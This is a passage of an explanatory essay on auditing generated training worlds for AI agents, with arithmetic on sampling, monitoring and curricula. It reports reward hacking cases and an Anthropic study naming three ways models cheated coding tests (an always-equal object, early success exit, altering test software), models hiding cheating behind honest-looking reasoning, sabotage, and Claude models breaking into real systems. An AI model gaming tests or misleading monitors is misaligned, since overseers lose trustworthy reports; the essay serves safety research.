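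The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that the Act includes the testing power but does not name any authorised testers. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which includes the 29 June changes, shows that the related offence of possessing an AI tool made to produce abuse images was still not in force. It is unclear whether the testing power has taken effect or whether anyone can yet rely on it.

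The defence may also be too narrow for some audits. It covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, which would suit a world generator. It might not cover searching a stored dataset for abuse images, as Thiel did, or watching recordings of an agent's practice to find bad training data rather than to test the generator.

### Testing a generator on chosen scenes

When the content is lawful, an auditor can more easily get extra examples of something rare from a generated world than from a web crawl. A crawl is a fixed set of pages that the auditor has to search, while a generator can produce as many examples as the auditor has the time and computing power to request.

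Suppose that a generator makes a cup vanish in 5% of the cases in which an agent puts it in a cupboard and shuts the door, but that the agent does this in only one of every 10,000 attempts. The fault then appears in one of every 200,000 attempts:

5% × 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005%.

An auditor who watched randomly chosen attempts would need about 600,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a cup vanish. If the auditor could set up the scene and repeatedly put a cup in a cupboard, 59 trials would give the same chance. A few hundred more would give a good estimate of how often the fault occurs. No auditor could do this with LAION-5B, because searching it for a certain kind of picture returns only what the crawler had already found.

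The auditor must still think to test cupboards. A backdoor is harder to find this way, because an auditor can run a million ordinary scenes without once using the trigger.

An index of stored recordings could help find faults that nobody anticipated. Developers could build one by running the recordings through a model like CLIP and keeping the list of numbers it produces for each frame. If a reviewer noticed a strange event, software could use the index to find similar frames in other attempts, as Thiel's team did with abuse images.

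Sampling one frame per second from a million ten-minute attempts gives 600 million frames. At 768 two-byte numbers per frame, the index would take up a little less than one terabyte, far less than the video itself. It would be of little use for finding a wrong reward, though, because a frame in which the agent received one can look completely normal.

Outside auditors could do some of this work without the developer's training data. Anyone with API access to a generator can test cupboards, if the company's terms allow it. This makes a closed generator easier to examine than a closed corpus, which outsiders can examine only by testing the models trained on it. But access to the generator doesn't reveal which scenes an agent practised in or what it did there.

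### A door that early agents never open

An agent's policy determines which parts of a generated world it sees. Training changes the policy, so auditors may learn little about the next version's attempts from those of the current one.

Suppose an agent practises delivering boxes in a generated warehouse. A door in one corner leads to a stairwell. Because of a scoring fault, a box that the agent drops down the stairs counts as delivered. Early versions of the agent can barely carry a box, and none of them opens the door.

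An auditor who samples 10,000 of these early attempts will find nothing wrong, because none of them reaches the stairwell. Even a person who watched every attempt would miss the fault.

Later the agent gets better at moving around and starts to try doors. When it accidentally drops a box down the stairs, the training software rewards it for a delivery. Dropping boxes is quicker than carrying them across the warehouse, so the agent does it more and more often. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

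| Stage of training | Attempts that reach the stairwell | Expected number in an audit of 10,000 | Chance that the audit includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 0 | 0% |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Late | 1 in 5 | 2,000 | Almost 100% |

The early audit would have been accurate for the attempts it covered, and misleading only if the developer treated it as certifying the whole world. The forecast from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en failed for a similar reason, but the old sample stopped applying only after somebody built a new dataset. In a training world, ordinary training is enough to make an earlier audit stop applying.

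In a code world, an auditor could find the fault without waiting for the agent to encounter it, by reading the code for the stairwell and the scoring. In a video world such as Genie's, the stairwell doesn't exist until somebody opens the door. The auditor could take the controls and open it, and should try every other door in sight, but can't try every sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences.

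A more practical approach is to repeat the audit as the agent changes. Before each major stage of training, the developer could pause learning, let the current version make several thousand attempts, and have people inspect a sample before the agent learns from any of them. Reviewers should look first at attempts in which the agent went somewhere new or its score suddenly rose. They should also check a random sample, since a fault that the agent has exploited for weeks no longer looks new. This would catch the stairwell in the middle stage if reviewers looked at the first few unusual deliveries. It would miss a hazard that the agent first reaches partway through a stage, so the interval between audits matters.

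### Using models to monitor training

Developers can also have AI models read the attempts that people don't have time to read. In October 2026, OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

Monitoring every attempt avoids the main weakness of random sampling, which can miss a rare event by leaving it out of the sample. Monitoring also continues as the policy changes. But it is automated filtering rather than human review, and people still have to decide what the monitor should look for and deal with what it reports.

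The second task can be manageable. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless attempts, people would have 10,000 false alarms to read. At two minutes each, that is about 333 hours, or two months of work for one person. Reading all million attempts at that speed would take the same person almost 17 years.

Auditors who read only the attempts a monitor flags can't learn how many bad ones it misses. A random sample of the unflagged attempts would reveal common misses, but finding rare ones would again require an enormous sample. Auditors could instead mix in attempts they know are faulty. If the monitor caught 180 of 200 such attempts, its recall would be about 90% for those kinds of fault. Its recall might be much lower for faults that no auditor had thought of.

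## Whether the precedent holds for learning by experience

Auditing a generated world is worth the effort only if the world is likely to have serious faults, and few studies have measured how common such faults are. Wang and colleagues searched 100 code worlds for bugs, but the SIMA Team reported no similar search of Genie 3's worlds. Much of the argument for expecting serious faults therefore relies on the precedent of web data.

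### The argument in four premises

The argument from precedent goes like this:

1. Web corpora that nobody reviewed contained grave contamination that their makers didn't know about.
2. The cause was the missing review, not something peculiar to the web.
3. Generated worlds also go unreviewed.
4. What is in a training source affects the system trained on it.

If all four premises are true, developers should expect unreviewed generated worlds to contain serious contamination that affects the agents that practise there.

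The audits of LAION-5B and Common Crawl establish that web corpora contained serious contamination. LAION's volunteers suspected that some abuse images had got past their filters, but they didn't know how many or where they were.

Missing review only partly explains why the datasets contained harmful images. Someone put the abuse images online before a crawler copied them, and a reviewer could only have removed them afterwards. ImageNet contained pornographic pictures even though people had reviewed it.

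Training worlds that people wrote by hand are a closer comparison. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of them in games and simulators. In one, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Its 40% success rate surprised the researchers, so they looked at what it was doing. The agent was staying on the first level to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate. Every monster then changes its appearance at each step, and when one happened to look like the Oracle, the reward software recorded a success.

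In another case, agents training to fight in StarCraft II learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The agents' rewards rose steadily, and their developers assumed training was going well.

Programmers wrote these worlds themselves, so a training world can have serious flaws even when people know its code well. In both cases, though, the researchers found the problem by watching the agents. That supports a weaker version of the premise, that a fault can persist without review, whatever caused it. But review can fail if the reviewer can't see clearly what the agent is doing. In a 2017 experiment, people judged on a screen whether a robot's claw was holding an object, and the agent learned to put the claw between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it.

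Generated worlds mostly go unreviewed. In SIMA 2's training, one model generated the Genie 3 worlds and another scored the attempts, and the makers of code worlds relied mainly on automated tests. Reviewers would also need to know what a correct world looks like. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of worlds that language models simulate or write, found that each project checks its worlds in its own way and that no standard of correctness applies across projects. The standard for whether a photograph shows the abuse of a child is the same in every dataset, but whether a cancelled flight should trigger a refund depends on the airline the model invented.

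That leaves the effect on the trained system. For web data, the evidence comes from GPT-2's toxic continuations, backdoors, and the filtering studies, which found a clearer effect on knowledge than on behaviour. For generated worlds, the most detailed evidence comes from Kieto's *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026). Kieto trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers, then tested it in the real game.

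The learned copy of the game reproduced the towers and the total damage fairly well, but it reproduced only 17% of the stuns, which briefly disable an opponent, and its heroes died far too rarely. In the real game, the trained agent used a stun before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the game's standard AI player. It also lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto infers that the agent learned the parts of the game that the model got right and missed the rest. This is one agent in one game, but it suggests that errors in a training world can shape an agent even when nothing in that world is offensive.

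### Differences between a crawl and a generator

One objection is that the worst contamination in web data recorded real crimes. Each abuse image in LAION-5B showed a real child, and every copy wronged that child again. A violent scene in a simulated street has no victim, because the generator isn't recording a real event.

The objection is right about most generated scenes, but a generator may have learned from such records and could reproduce a photograph of a real child. Even a scene that copies nobody can be illegal. Still, the objection narrows the argument considerably. Crimes against real people are mainly a problem in the generator's training data, where developers can use hash matching and the other methods that worked on web images. The generated worlds are more likely to be contaminated by false physics, broken tasks and wrong rewards, which harm no one until an agent acts on what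 it has learned.

A second objection is that developers have far more control over a generated world than over a crawl. They can ask for a kitchen, reset it after each attempt, and generate a new one if something is wrong with it. LAION, by contrast, could not recall copies of its dataset that people had already downloaded.

This objection is strongest for code worlds. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) recommend using worlds written as programs when control and checking matter most, and learned world models when variety matters most. In a code world, a developer who finds a bug in a refund tool can correct the line, rerun the old attempts and see what changes.

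The developer has less control over a video world than it seems. Another kitchen from the same generator may have the same fault, and a new kitchen doesn't undo what an agent has already learned from the faulty one. Being able to reset and regenerate a world doesn't help anyone find a fault, though it makes repair easier once somebody has found one.

The third objection is the most serious because, if it is right, contamination might not affect an agent at all. In pretraining, a language model practises predicting every page it gets, including the hateful ones. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An agent that walks past a hateful poster on its way to a lollipop is rewarded for finding the lollipop, and the training gives it no particular reason to repeat what the poster says.

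For offensive content, this is largely correct. It also means that reward errors matter more than they would in a web corpus, as the arithmetic of a common training method shows. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained robot policies this way inside a video world model. The software makes a group of attempts at the same task and calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

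A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to find a lollipop. Three fail and score 0. In the fourth, Genie turns a jar into a lollipop as the agent approaches, and the scorer gives it 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the false success has an advantage of 1.5 and each failure has −0.5. Training therefore reinforces the false success three times as strongly as it discourages any one failure. A single false page in a web corpus gets no such extra weight over the pages around it.

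Some agents also learn directly from what they observe. Li, Wang and colleagues describe several projects that first train an agent to predict what will happen after each action, without any reward, and then begin reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the agent learns from everything it observes, much as a language model does in pretraining. If a cup vanishes from a cupboard, the agent learns to expect that, whether or not the task involves cups.

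The precedent of unreviewed web data gives developers good reason to expect serious faults in unreviewed generated worlds. But it is a poor guide to what those faults will be, because offensive content matters less in training an agent than wrong rewards and inaccurate physics.

The precedent also understates the danger, because an agent's behaviour determines which experiences it has next. Training a language model on a page doesn't make that page more common in the corpus, but if a flaw in a generated world yields high reward, training leads the agent back to it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that errors in a world model compound along the paths the agent chooses.

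### The missing fireballs

Researchers had seen this happen years before Genie. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left and right to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

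The copy of the game was built from 10,000 games played with random moves. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use those numbers and the agent's action to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent was tiny, with 1,088 parameters, and practised only inside these predictions before playing the real game.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The learned copy only approximated the rules, and training found movements for which the approximation was wrong. The agent could also read the prediction network's internal memory, which no player of the real game can do, and Ha and Schmidhuber thought this made such tricks easier to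 find.

To address this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the copy less predictable. The prediction network produces a range of possible next moments and picks one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the network nearly always picks the most likely outcome. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent 100 times in the real game.

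| Temperature | Average score in the learned copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves, no training | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the agent scored almost the maximum in the copy but did slightly worse than random moves in the real game. The monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the agent did, because firing was never the most likely next event, so the agent never learned to dodge. It was not cheating as it had in the early experiments, where its own movements stopped the fireballs.

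More randomness helped with both problems. Monsters fired again, and a movement that had put out fireballs no longer worked reliably. The best agent was trained in a copy that was harder than the real game, although that agent's scores varied widely. With the randomness set to 1.30, the copy was so erratic that the agent learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the setting as a trade-off between realism and how easily an agent can exploit the copy.

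A content filter would not have caught this fault, because every frame showed an ordinary scene from the game, with monsters standing in a room. The fault was that no fireballs appeared over hundreds of frames. Anyone following the agent's scores inside the copy would have seen excellent progress. Only a test in the real game showed that the agent had learned nothing useful.

### Exploits in recent world models

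World models are much better than they were in 2018, and developers now rely on them more. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes an agent that improves entirely inside a learned world model, with rewards from a learned reward model. Both models can be wrong, and the agent gets no correction from the real environment during this stage of training.

Kieto's experiment shows how hard the problem can be to notice. At one stage, the agent was winning about a third of its real games from one side of the map. When Kieto trained it further, it repeatedly improved to about 30 wins in 60, then collapsed to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The collapse came just as quickly at a much lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

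No measurement inside the learned game gave a useful warning. The agent's reward there had a correlation of only 0.23 with its real wins, while its kills in the real game had a correlation of 0.84 with them (0 means unrelated, and 1 means rising and falling together perfectly). The agent was learning to stop fighting, because the learned game rewarded it too much for safely gathering experience points and penalised it for dying.

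When Kieto tested the learned game on the data it was trained on, the game predicted about the right number of tower falls. In games played by the trained agent, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, so it was least reliable in the situations the agent had moved into. Auditing the original data would not have revealed this error.

Kieto kept retraining the learned game on recordings of the agent's newest real games, which brought the predicted number of tower falls to within 16% of the real number. Kieto also penalised the agent for moving too far from the version that had done best in real games. With both remedies in place and the penalty for dying removed, the agent won 421 of 600 real games (70%) from the same side. It won none from the other side, where the standard AI player also won none against itself.

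Work on robots has found similar problems. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a video world model in which a robot arm appears to pick up an object, although the same actions fail on the real arm. A policy rewarded for the imagined success learns to repeat the failed grasp. The team limited this by starting many practice attempts close to the difficult moment, so that errors had less time to build up, and by updating the world model with new recordings once the policy had changed. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method using the same amount of original data. Success on three tasks with a real Franka arm rose from 51% to 80%.

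*HaWMPO* used a second model to judge how far each generated clip could be trusted. When people checked 50 clips, they marked 18 as hallucinated, meaning that the world model had made a serious mistake. The training software reduced the reward for suspicious clips:

adjusted reward = (1 − α × hallucination score) × original reward.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, which was 2.8 points better than the strongest alternative the team tested. However, the best α for two of the three groups of tasks was 0.3. At that setting, even a clip with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward, so a false success still receives much more reward than a genuine failure.

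These results are encouraging for learned copies of real things, because developers can compare a copied game with the original and an imagined grasp with a real one. Kieto's loop played about 46,000 real games, mostly to decide which version of the agent to keep. A candy store that Genie invents from one sentence has no original, so a developer would have to test the agent in other places and hope that they reveal the same faults.

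### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments

Each exploit described so far did damage by producing an agent that fails at its task. Rewarding an exploit may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding environments from the company's real training of its Claude models.

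The researchers began with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat. In one version of the experiment, the instructions for each task described the cheats. In the other, the researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about the cheats, mixed with ordinary pretraining text. The model then practised programming tasks by reinforcement learning and received a reward when its code passed the tests.

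There were three ways to pass without solving the problem:

- create an object that reports being equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds
- exit the program with a code that means success before the tests run
- alter the testing software so that it records failures as passes.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. The team then ran six evaluations of other kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with those from before the reinforcement learning. Training on the documents had not worsened the model's results, but learning to cheat did. The model cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code, although it had not been rewarded for any of this. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

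Preventing the cheating helped, and so did more varied safety training. A third measure that helped, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the habit no longer spread to other behaviour, plausibly because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

Later results are more mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and the same three cheats. When the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat at most of the settings. When the models' only information about the cheats came from synthetic documents, two learned to cheat and two did not.

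The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs based on documents alone, the worst model misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across the six evaluations, mostly because of its 65% rate on one evaluation, "Frame Colleague". In two of the four models, training on the documents had already increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. The increase is some evidence that an AI system can learn bad behaviour from its training documents as well as from rewards.

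The replication doesn't settle whether inoculation prompting works. A reader of the post pointed out that the instruction "please hack" led to the most misbehaviour on average, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's result. The reply was that the differences were too uncertain to conclude much from. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the further concern that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

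Golechha and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, as Kieto did. With the penalty, some models kept cheating but wrote out reasoning in which they appeared to be solving the problem honestly, so a monitor that relied on the written reasoning could miss the cheating. The two penalties had different purposes, so Kieto's may not have the same effect, but a developer who uses one to keep an agent stable should check what it does to the agent's stated reasons.

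Misbehaviour can't always be traced to a reward. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The reasoning of one model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in its training records, but it did not become more common as training went on, so the training environments did not seem to reward it directly. The company could not identify a single root cause.

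Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach better behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It has also renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models become more capable. A leading company builds and monitors these environments for its own use. A developer who generates thousands of worlds and reads none of them is less likely to notice which ones reward cheating.

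### How a curriculum can multiply a rare flaw

An agent can return to a flaw within one world, as in the warehouse where it learned to drop boxes down the stairs. The training software can also send the agent back to a flaw if it uses a curriculum, which is a procedure that chooses later worlds based on how earlier ones went.

Suppose that a developer generates a large set of worlds and that 1 in 10,000 has a flaw that pays the agent twice as much as an ordinary world. After each round of training, the software draws the next set of worlds in proportion to the reward they paid. A flawed world is then twice as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, so the odds of meeting a flawed world double:

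odds after n rounds = 2ⁿ × (1 ÷ 9,999).

The odds are the ratio of flawed worlds to ordinary ones, so the flawed share of all worlds is odds ÷ (1 + odds). After 10 rounds, the odds are 1,024 ÷ 9,999, or about 0.102, so the share is 0.102 ÷ 1.102, or about 9%.

| Rounds | Flawed share with the curriculum | Flawed share of a fixed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.01% |
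| 13 | 45% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.01% |

If one page in 10,000 of a fixed corpus is bad, that proportion stays the same however many times a model trains on the corpus.

The growth depends heavily on how much extra reward the flaw gives. If a flawed world gave only 10% more reward than an ordinary one, its share would take about 95 rounds to reach 45%. The extra reward can also shrink. An agent that succeeds in half of the ordinary worlds would get twice as much reward in a world that marks every attempt as a success, but this advantage would disappear if the agent learned to succeed everywhere. The share also would not grow until the agent discovered the flaw, which may take many rounds.

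Few developers would choose worlds by reward alone, because the agent would spend its time on tasks it could already do. Some systems make tasks harder once the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, which would tend to move the agent away from a world that always gives a reward. Agent-World, by contrast, generates more tasks of the kinds an agent fails at, so if some of those tasks are impossible, it could keep producing them.

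A model that sets a curriculum can also exploit the reward it gets for doing so. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called PAIRED, in which one AI model creates challenges for two agents and earns a reward when the first does much better than the second. This reward was meant to produce challenges that were difficult but possible. When researchers tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, the challenge-setting model seemed to tell the two agents apart. It made the task easier for the first and pushed harder against the second, which widened the gap without producing useful practice. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished them.
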